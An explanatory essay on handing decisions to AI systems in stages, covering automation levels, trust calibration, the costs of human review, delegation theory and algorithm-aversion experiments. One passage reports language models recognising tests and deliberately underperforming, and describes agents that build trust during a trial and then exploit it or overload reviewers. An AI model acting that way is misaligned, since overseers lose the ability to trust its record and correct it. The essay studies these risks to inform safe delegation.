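# Handing decisions to AI systems in stages, and matching trust to reliability

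## What it means to delegate a decision and to trust a system correctly

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving the system the authority to make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. A bank delegates when it lets its software refuse a loan without asking an employee. A programmer delegates when they let an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages) change code that nobody then reads. People and institutions usually hand over this authority in stages, with the system first advising, then acting when a person approves, then acting while a person supervises, and finally acting alone. Each stage is defined by what the system may do without a person's approval. Engineers and psychologists began studying such transfers in autopilots, factory controllers and remote-controlled machines decades before modern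 AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### Task, authority and responsibility

A traveller who asks an assistant for a list of flights has handed over a task. If the assistant may also choose a flight and pay for it, the traveller has handed over authority as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), makes a similar distinction. To count as delegation under its definition, splitting a job into parts and sending them out must also assign authority and responsibility, so that someone has to answer for the outcome.

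A person can delegate authority to an AI agent and remain responsible for what the agent does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes verifiable digital identities for AI agents, defines ownership as the link between an agent and the human who answers for it, and delegation as a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The right lapses at the end of the period, and Alice can withdraw it earlier if the agent misbehaves. As the owner, she is accountable whether or not the agent currently holds any authority.

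This arrangement puts a strain on the person. In its 2003 design standard for automated systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that the user stay in command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation fails. But it also warns that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it, and that those who are no longer actively involved may respond more slowly in an emergency and lose skills over time. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) describes the case where a design turns an active controller into a passive monitor while society still holds that person responsible for the result. Much of the difficulty with the middle stages of delegation comes from this mismatch between control and responsibility.

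### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known description of the stages comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Full autonomy was not yet technically possible, so Sheridan and Verplank set out intermediate arrangements that would bring some of its benefits. Later authors condensed their scheme into the ten levels below. The right-hand column matches the levels to the four stages of advising, acting with approval, acting under supervision and acting alone.

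| Level | What the computer does | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advises |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Advises |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advises |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Acts with approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acts under supervision |
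| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Acts under supervision |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Acts alone |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects the event for reporting | Acts alone |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Acts alone |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because if the person is asleep or busy, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6. Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) when a task carries more uncertainty and risk.

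A single number cannot describe most real systems, because a decision has parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A hospital program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might automatically pull blood pressure and laboratory results from every patient's record and compute a risk score, which would put it near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing. If it then recommends one treatment but cannot give a drug, it is at level 4 for choosing and level 1 for acting. An infusion pump has nearly the opposite profile, because a doctor chooses the dose and the pump delivers it all night unattended. Calling both machines "semi-autonomous"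 would hide which parts of the decision each one leaves to people.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the level of automation for each function. The main criterion is how the automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, followed by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put human performance first because automation changes people's work and can create new demands for coordination, even where a designer might expect it only to reduce work.

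Even with four functions, the idea of levels has critics. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that the levels do not form a true order. Listing options (level 2) ranks below selecting one, but a computer that filters the list may have more power over the outcome than the person who picks from it, if that person has no other way to learn what the options are. They also point out that the scale mixes two meanings of "autonomy": doing a job without help, and being free from outside control. A machine that does all the work of a task, but only on a person's order, is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second, yet the scale places it somewhere in the middle. The rating also depends on where one draws the boundary of the task. A car that can follow a road but cannot cope with traffic is semi-autonomous as a driver and fully autonomous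 as a road-follower.

Later readers are partly to blame. Johnson and colleagues note that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but other researchers stretched it to whole jobs and teams. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. According to a critique on the STS Roundtable site, a one-dimensional scale fits only situations where more automation must mean less human control, yet such scales remain influential. A familiar example is the car industry's levels of driving automation.

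Despite this criticism, the levels are still a compact way to record what a machine may do unasked when they are applied to one well-defined decision. But "level 7" by itself doesn't make a stage of delegation clear. Someone has to name the decision and the function, as in "may issue refunds under $50 without approval."

### Trust and reliance

How far up the scale a system should go depends partly on whether the people around it can judge when to believe it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is a long review that later work still builds on. It treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will serve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or letting it act.

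Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but other factors also affect whether they do. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust a program but follow it because the employer insists. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of whether people use a system, and even weaker evidence of whether they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. It concludes that trust ratings do not show this, and that researchers have not yet agreed on what does. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so even the better measures come mostly from people with no professional stake in the task.

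People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or neglect it, which they called disuse. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. AI researchers now usually call accepting a wrong recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance.

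Disuse can be an understandable response to bad design. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which are common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. The crew has good reason to start ignoring the alarm, but will then also ignore it on the one flight with a fault. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people who have to operate it.

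Trusting a system correctly, then, takes more than trusting it moderately. Lee and See measure good trust in three ways, which the sepsis program can illustrate.

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A nurse who expects the program to be right nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, has too much trust. Expecting three in ten would be too little.
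- **Resolution** is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the program is nearly perfect for adults and no better than a coin toss for newborns, while the nurse's confidence slips only from 80% to 75% between the two, resolution is poor.
- **Specificity** is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A nurse with high functional specificity trusts the program's reading of laboratory results and doubts its treatment advice, if that is where its strengths lie. High temporal specificity means trusting it less on the night a sensor fails.

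### Why a matching rate of reliance is not enough

Calibration alone can mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two users, Ana and Ben, each follow it in 80. Ana picks her 80 cases at random, so on average she follows the AI to 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Ben reads each case and follows it to 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Suppose also that every case is a yes-or-no question and that the user's own first answer was always the opposite of the AI's, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation gives a right decision. Ana then averages 68 right decisions out of 100, and Ben makes 92.

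| | AI right, user follows | AI wrong, user follows (over-reliance) | AI right, user rejects (under-reliance) | AI wrong, user rejects | Right decisions in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Someone who always follows | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Ana and Ben both rely on the AI at a rate equal to its accuracy, but only Ben can tell its good answers from its bad ones. He does better than the AI or any human in the table could do alone, while Ana does worse than someone who follows the AI blindly. If the AI is right more often than a person who cannot spot its errors, that person does best to follow it every time rather than match their reliance to its accuracy.

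Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this distinction into a measure. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, since agreement reveals nothing about who followed whom. They then compute four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the information in each case
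- R′, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- B, the real person's score

The gap between R and the baseline, Δ, is the most a person and an AI can gain by working together. Reliance loss, (R − R′)/Δ, is the share of that gain lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (R′ − B)/Δ, is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

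In the example, the baseline is 80. If the case files contain enough information to identify every error, R is 100 and Δ is 20. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in exactly 80 cases, so neither Ana nor Ben has any reliance loss. Ana's discrimination loss is 32/20, or 1.6, so she loses more than the whole possible gain. Ben's is 8/20, or 0.4.

The same pattern appears in real data from at least one experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would have done little for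 them; they needed help spotting its errors. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding human judgement. Judging case by case whether to follow the AI is useful only where people know something that the AI has missed.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a simpler measure, based on whether people change their minds. Researchers record a person's first answer, show the AI's recommendation, and record the final answer. They then calculate how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Ana would score 80% and 20%, and Ben 95% and 80%. The procedure is artificial, because few people at work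 write down an answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

### Technical and value-laden decisions

All these measures work only if someone can later count the right answers. That is possible for technical decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, where people agree on the goal and can check whether the result was right. A value-laden decision, such as which of two patients should get the only available liver, depends on how to weigh interests or principles. Informed people can disagree about it even when they agree on the facts, and no later event will prove the choice correct.

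Tomašev and colleagues also sort tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and by how far success is a matter of preference. A mathematical proof requires little trust in its author because a computer can check it. For a logo, a human has to keep saying what counts as good, and one client's taste settles the matter. But a public decision usually affects people whose interests conflict, and it is often unclear whose preference the system should serve.

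Lee and See list three grounds for trusting a system: performance (its record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). For a technical decision, trust can rest mostly on a long record of performance. For a value-laden one, there is no agreed record to consult, so people have to rely on process and purpose.

Many decisions, such as bail, require both a prediction and a judgement. After someone is charged with a crime, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge must predict whether the defendant will return to court. Researchers can check that prediction only for defendants who are released, which complicates field studies of bail. The judge must also decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

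Suppose a program estimates a 60% risk that a defendant will not return to court, and two judges both accept the figure. Judge Adams thinks that jailing someone who would have returned is as bad as releasing someone who does not. For her, release carries an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and detention 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she detains the defendant. Judge Brown thinks that needless jailing is three times as bad as a mistaken release. For him, detention carries an expected harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 for release, so he releases the defendant. The risk must exceed 50% for Judge Adams to detain someone and 75% for Judge Brown. A more accurate program could change the 60% estimate, but it could not determine which threshold is right. A third judge might reject the calculation altogether, on the principle that the state should not jail people for something they have not yet done.

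There is some experimental evidence that people treat a probability and a choice as separate matters. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online study in which participants read defendants' profiles, saw an AI's assessment, and gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no answer. No fixed rule connected the two. The study bears on bail only indirectly, because the participants were not judges and their yes-or-no answers were forecasts that affected no one's liberty. Still, if people do not apply a steady threshold in that setting, it would be rash to infer a judge's threshold from the judge's predictions.

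How much of a bail decision is delegated to a program therefore depends on what it displays. If it displays "60%", it provides analysis and leaves the judge to set the threshold. If it displays "high risk", its designers have already chosen a cut-off and so answered part of the value question. If it displays "detain", they have answered all of it in advance, even though the judge still signs the order and the program's output counts only as advice on the ten-level scale.

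## Theory: when to widen a system's authority

Judge Adams and Judge Brown draw different conclusions from the same 60% because they disagree about how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Where an institution has agreed on how bad each mistake is, similar arithmetic can help it decide when a system may move from acting with approval to acting alone. The simplest version compares the burden of a human check with the harm it prevents.

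### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and each error costs L. A reviewer who checks a decision before it takes effect costs r in working time and catches a share d of the errors. Without review, the expected cost of a decision is p × L. With review it is r + p × (1 − d) × L, because the company pays the reviewer and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. Review therefore pays only if

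r < p × d × L

Suppose a company's AI system decides refund claims and errs in 2% of cases. Each review costs $3, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Review breaks even when the cost of an error, L, is $3 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $300. If an error costs less than that, the company saves money by letting the system act alone.

But reviewers get tired, and nearly everything they read is correct. If they start to skim and catch only 10% of errors, the break-even loss rises to $3 / (0.02 × 0.1) = $1,500. Checking a decision where an error would cost $1,000 no longer saves more than it costs. The AI makes the same errors as before, but more of them reach customers. The reviews are no longer worth their cost because the reviewers are catching less, which is no reason to give the system more authority.

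The formula also ignores a third option, which is to keep the AI out of the decision. Suppose an employee working without it takes $8 worth of time and errs in 1% of cases. The expected cost per decision is then:

| Cost of an error | AI alone | AI with alert reviewer (catches 50%) | AI with tired reviewer (catches 10%) | Employee alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.60 | $10.00 |
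| $600 | $12.00 | $9.00 | $13.80 | $14.00 |
| $2,000 | $40.00 | $23.00 | $39.00 | $28.00 |

When an error costs $600, the best arrangement is to have an alert reviewer check the AI's decisions. If only tired reviewers are available, the company should let the AI act alone, though each decision then costs $3 more than it would with an alert reviewer. When an error costs $2,000, having only tired reviewers is instead a reason to give the decision back to an employee.

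Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the alert reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the system's correct decisions, and each mistake also costs $600, this adds an average of 0.98 × 0.01 × $600 = $5.88 to the cost of each decision. The total with review rises from $9 to $14.88, which is more than the cost of using the AI alone.

The catch rate d also depends on how much reviewers have to read. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving by default, a habit researchers can measure in real users from usage records, discussed later. They suggest demanding human effort only where stakes or uncertainty are high. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 20 errors, 12 of them among the 200 decisions the system marks as uncertain. A tired reviewer who reads all 1,000 catches two errors for $3,000. A reviewer who reads only the 200, and stays alert enough to catch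 half of the 12 errors, finds six for $600.

### What a clean record proves

Using the threshold requires an estimate of p, the system's true error rate, which usually comes from the system's record. Even a record with no failures only puts an upper bound on p. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. After 300 cases without an error, the bound is 1%, because a system that errs 1% of the time would have such a record only about one time in twenty. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

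Whether such a bound is good enough depends on L. For a $50 refund, an error rate of 1% means an expected loss of 50 cents. For an action that could cost $10 million, 30,000 cases without an error are still compatible with an expected loss of $1,000 per action.

A failure enters the record only if somebody notices it. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, then after 300 cases without a caught error, the rate of caught errors is probably below 1%, but the true error rate could be as high as 10%. Whether review pays depends on p × d, the rate of caught errors, which is what the review log measures. If an error costs $30,000 and a review costs $3, then 30,000 reviews without a catch are good evidence that the reviews are not worth their cost, but poor evidence that the system is accurate, since reviewers who never read anything would have produced the same log. The company could tell an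 accurate system from ineffective review by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

The bound also covers only cases like those in the record. Three hundred near-identical claims from one faulty batch of kettles are closer to one test than to 300. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Widening the system's authority also changes the cases it handles. If the company raises the limit for unreviewed refunds from $50 to $500, the system will receive claims for more expensive products and, once people learn of the new limit, more fraudulent claims. Its record on refunds of up to $50 contains little information about either.

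An update to the model is a harder problem, because the record belongs to the old version. Strictly, the count starts again at zero. The company can run old cases through the new version to check whether it has become worse at those, but it may make new kinds of error on other cases. Connecting two systems with good records creates a similar problem. Rovatsos (2022), in *Incremental Autonomy*, imagines a care home that connects a room monitor to a phone assistant that controls devices in the room. The assistant misinterprets a command and a device malfunctions. The resident tries to correct it, and the monitor mistakes this for an incident that needs attention. Tests of each system alone would not have included that case.

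### Setting limits when goals differ

So far the system's errors have been accidents. Economists who study delegation usually worry instead about an agent who knows more than the person they work for (the principal) but wants a slightly different result. The standard model comes from Bengt Holmström's 1984 work, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates it in a simple form. The right decision is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent sees t, and the agent prefers t + b, where b is the agent's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision made and the one that side wanted. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently and can only choose which decisions to allow.

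The best rule is to let the agent choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b, as long as the bias b is less than one half. Suppose the right refund is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and the company's AI system, trained partly on customer satisfaction, is biased towards paying $10 too much. The company should let it pay anything up to $90. If the bias is $30, the ceiling should fall to $70. If the bias is $50 or more, discretion is worthless, and the company might as well pay every claimant $50.

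The fixed $50 refund has an expected loss of 833, measured in squared dollars. Giving the system with the $10 bias unlimited discretion lowers the loss to 100, and the $90 ceiling lowers it further to 87. With the $30 bias, unlimited discretion has an expected loss of 900, which is worse than giving the system no discretion, but the $70 ceiling lowers the loss to 540. A limit can therefore make it worthwhile to delegate to a system that should not have unlimited discretion.

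A ceiling is not always the best limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, show that allowing a continuous range of decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. When only a few situations are possible, Anesi and Seidmann find that the principal should also remove some options from the middle. Their example is a jury that is unsure whether a defendant committed murder and is tempted to compromise on manslaughter. A judge can prevent that compromise by forbidding conviction for an offence the jurors do not believe happened.

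Anesi and Seidmann also show that more expertise can make a biased agent less useful. At intermediate levels of bias, the principal can sometimes do better with an agent who cannot tell certain situations apart, because that agent has fewer chances to steer the result. So it would be a mistake to widen a system's authority just because a new version is more capable, without checking whether it still has the old bias.

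The principal could also keep the decision and ask the agent for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that the principal does better to hand over control, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's own uncertainty. A principal who knows that an adviser exaggerates will discount the advice, the adviser will allow for the discount, and precise advice stops being believable. In the refund example with the $10 bias, the most informative advice the company can believe is just "small" or "large." The company then pays $15 or $65, and its expected loss is 308, about three times the loss from giving the system unlimited discretion. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

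That result challenges the view that approval is a safe halfway stage, but it applies to AI only if the system adapts to how people use its advice. If a system always adds $10 and the company knows this, a clerk can subtract $10 and nothing is lost. The problem is more likely to arise when developers train a system on whether people approve its proposals, because this rewards whatever gets approved.

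### Who decides in practice

A reviewer may have the right to reject every proposal and still control very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal learns the answer with probability E and then picks the project she likes most. The agent learns it with probability e, and if only he has learned it, she accepts his proposal.

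Suppose a reviewer understands 10% of cases well enough to judge them herself, and the AI has a proposal in 95%. She makes the real decision in that 10%. In another 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, the AI's proposal goes through because she has no better alternative, and in the remaining 4.5% nothing happens. As the share of cases she understands falls towards zero, she becomes a reviewer who approves everything. If her employer then lets the system act without approval, its formal authority will grow a great deal but its real authority will hardly change.

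Approving without checking is rational in this model only because the agent's favourite project is assumed to be at least acceptable to the principal, while one picked blindly could be much worse. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where one of the possible projects would harm the principal. If the agent can provide evidence that the principal can verify, she should approve his proposal only after he has shown that it is not the harmful one. A reviewer with no time to investigate can do the same with an AI agent, for example by refusing to approve a payment unless the matching invoice is attached.

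Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the agent. A principal with many subordinates knows less about each one's work, and when a decision is urgent she will check it more briefly or not at all. An AI agent can create both conditions by sending requests quickly while a person waits for the job to finish.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost. This closely matches the stage in which an AI system acts under supervision. If reversing a decision costs $100, a sensible supervisor will leave alone any mistake that costs $60. This kind of supervision therefore protects against large losses but not small ones, however many there are.

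Some of the theory doesn't carry over to AI easily. For Aghion and Tirole, the main benefit of delegation is that people work harder to learn about a decision when nobody can overrule them. Software doesn't reduce its effort because a manager can overrule it. But the principal still has less reason to stay informed once she has given up formal authority, and this will make it harder to take the authority back.

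Real authority is also hard to measure. Counting how often the principal overrules the agent can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole note, agents hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A 99% approval rate could come from a reviewer who does not read the proposals, or from a system that has adapted to a strict reviewer by submitting only what it expects to be approved.

### Starting small, and agents that wait

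People who are unsure of a partner often start with something minor. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studies two partners who each know their own motives but not the other's. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the best arrangements for this kind of partnership, the stakes generally start low and grow, and good partners quickly become distinguishable from bad ones. Two good partners can make cooperation work however pessimistic they are at first. A research grant summary on Grantome explains that low stakes are useful because someone who would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, when cheating does little damage. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, bring the model closer to staged delegation. A principal alone sets the size of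 the project in each period, and the agent, who privately knows its gain from betrayal, decides whether to cooperate.

How fast the stakes grow also matters, because raising limits too quickly gives bad agents a reason to imitate good ones. In a much simplified example, imagine a cheat who can steal the full spending limit once, earns nothing from honest work, and values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If the limit is $100 now and $105 next month, waiting is worth $94.50, so the cheat steals now and the principal loses $100. If next month's limit is $200, waiting is worth $180, so the cheat behaves perfectly until then.

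*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this danger. A principal must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are unknown, and the agent can demonstrate reliability only through its actions. Agents become credible by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful work, and in some situations they can then gain by exploiting that reputation. The 3/n bound does not protect against this because it assumes that failures arrive at random, whereas Sobel's agent chooses when to fail and gains most by failing when the principal trusts it most.

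It is uncertain how far this applies to AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also cite controlled experiments in which advanced language models recognised that researchers were testing them, or deliberately performed below their ability. A system without a long-term plan could still defeat a trial period by behaving differently in cases that look like tests.

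Starting small is still worthwhile because it limits the damage from both incompetence and bad motives. But it exposes bad motives only if the agent is impatient. The cheat in the example gives itself away only because it prefers $100 now to $105 later, and nobody has shown that an AI system with unwanted goals would share that preference. A permanent limit on what a system can do in one step protects against a patient agent in a way that a longer record does not.

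### Handing over some cases and keeping others

A company can let an AI system decide the refund claims it handles well and send the rest to people. The simplest way is to have the system pass on any case where its confidence is low. In 2018 the machine-learning researchers David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel argued that this ignores how well the person would handle the case, which may be even harder for them than for the AI. Their approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to choose which cases to pass on based on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own.

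Suppose 100 claims fall into three groups:

| Type of claim | Number | AI right | Employee right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 70 | 99% | 95% |
| From a customer the staff know | 20 | 85% | 95% |
| Contradictory documents | 10 | 60% | 50% |

The AI alone gets 92.3 claims right on average, and the employee alone gets 90.5. If the AI hands over every claim where its confidence is below 80%, the employee receives the claims with contradictory documents, and the total falls to 91.3. If it instead hands over the claims where the employee is more likely to be right, the employee receives the claims from known customers, and the total rises to 94.3. When a person's time costs money, the gain in accuracy must also cover that cost. If each review costs $3 and each error costs $300, handing over a claim is worthwhile only when the employee is more than one percentage point more likely than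 the AI to get it right.

In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found a practical way to train a system to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. Their method treats "pass this to the person" as one more answer the system can give. They proved that, with enough data, their training objective leads to the best possible rule for dividing up the cases.

Learning to defer requires records of what people decided in similar cases and which decisions turned out right. These records go out of date because, once the system handles the ordinary cases, employees see only unusual ones. They may get better at these with practice, or worse because they have lost familiarity with ordinary cases. The method also gives the system authority over which cases people see, so no one reviews the cases where it is confident but wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the cases it keeps would give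 people some chance of finding such errors.

Both papers deal with single predictions, but an AI agent takes many connected steps, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for this kind of multi-step work. They have not tested it in an experiment, but two of its criteria fit the cost formula well.

One is verifiability. An easy check lowers r and raises d, so review is worthwhile more often. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, they would keep splitting it until the available tests can check each piece. For example, a request to "improve our website" might become a list of broken links to repair and a target for loading time.

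The other criterion is reversibility, which affects L. A mistake in a draft email takes a minute to fix, but nobody can take the email back once the agent has sent it outside the company. Tomašev and colleagues also list financial trades and deleted databases as irreversible, and they want an agent to get explicit confirmation before such steps. If a reversible step fails, the system may automatically hand it to another agent, but if the step was irreversible and critical, the work must stop or go to a person.

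In their scheme, authority can shrink as well as grow. An agent with a poor reputation works under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while a trusted one works with little intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, it loses its permissions at once. For high-stakes work, even a trusted agent gets access only for the task at hand, which helps against Sobel's agent by limiting the access it can gain through a good reputation.

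### Decisions without an agreed loss

To apply any of these models, someone has to recognise an error and quantify its harm. In the earlier example, two patients need the same liver. If a transplant committee of nine splits five to four and an AI system recommends the minority's patient, nobody can say that it erred. The hospital could make p measurable by defining an error as any disagreement with the committee's majority. But the system would then gain authority by predicting the committee's decisions, including those shaped by habit and prejudice, and a recommendation fairer than the majority's would count as an error.

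In defining the bias b, Holmström also assumes a single principal with settled preferences, but patients, families, surgeons and the public each want something different from a transplant system. Aghion and Tirole note that when principals disagree, an agent may be able to play them off against each other and get its own way.

Splitting the task helps only up to a point. The hospital can separately check the system's figures for each patient's chance of survival and time on the waiting list. But no further splitting will let it check the system's answer on how much a year of waiting should count against a better chance of survival. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people can disagree about subjective work even with precise scoring rules, and they would send disputes to a panel of human experts or AI agents. A panel can settle who gets paid, but its ruling on the liver would be another opinion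 about how to weigh the two patients.

Bail decisions involve both difficulties. Judge Brown thinks needless jailing is three times as bad as Judge Adams does, so reviewing a program's recommendations to detain becomes worthwhile for him at one third of the error rate it would take for her. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so neither judge can learn that error rate from the program's record. The record would show no failures even if the program recommended jail for everyone.

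## Laboratory experiments: how trust changes with experience and control

In a bail case, nobody may ever learn whether the program was wrong. Psychologists avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, such as estimating how a past student performed or what a man in a photograph weighs. They can then change one thing at a time, such as whether people see the system fail, and count how many answers people get wrong because they trust it too much or too little.

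### People drop a better forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. Their task was to estimate how past applicants had ranked among their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. The model used the same facts. Before betting, some participants made 15 practice estimates and saw how far off they were, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their pay in ten more rounds, at $1 for each estimate within five percentiles of the actual rank.

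The model was more accurate than the participants, missing by 22 percentiles on average to their 27. Yet people who had seen its results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People were more forgiving of themselves. Their confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be chance.

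Two more online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a task where the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Watching the model still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was weaker. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both forecasters and choosing the model was about −0.38 in the first study, and −0.12 and −0.15 in the airline studies. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's estimates and a stranger's, and the correlation was −0.23, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

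Across the five studies, people who saw both forecasters were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. An employer who runs an AI system alongside its staff for a trial period might therefore fail to persuade them to rely on it, even if it outperforms them.

Participants who saw the model perform lost trust in it, and their trust became better calibrated as a result. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. People who had watched it expected 15, which was still too generous but much closer. They expected only 9 exact answers from themselves. Their choices still got worse, because the better bet depends on whether the model beats the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. Even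 among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, those who had seen it perform chose it less often (55%, compared with 63%).

### A small right to adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants learned the model's average error and then chose between its forecasts and their own. One group had to take the model's forecasts unchanged. Other groups could move every forecast by a limited amount, or overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely. The table gives the share who chose the model.

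| Task | Participants | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Ten forecasts overruled freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| School test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

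The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether participants chose to use the model. The test-score model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so moving its forecast by 2 percentiles could barely improve it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, participants with this option had very little real authority, but it was enough to persuade many of them to use the model. On average, people who could move a forecast by 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.3, and people who could move it by 10 moved it by only 5.

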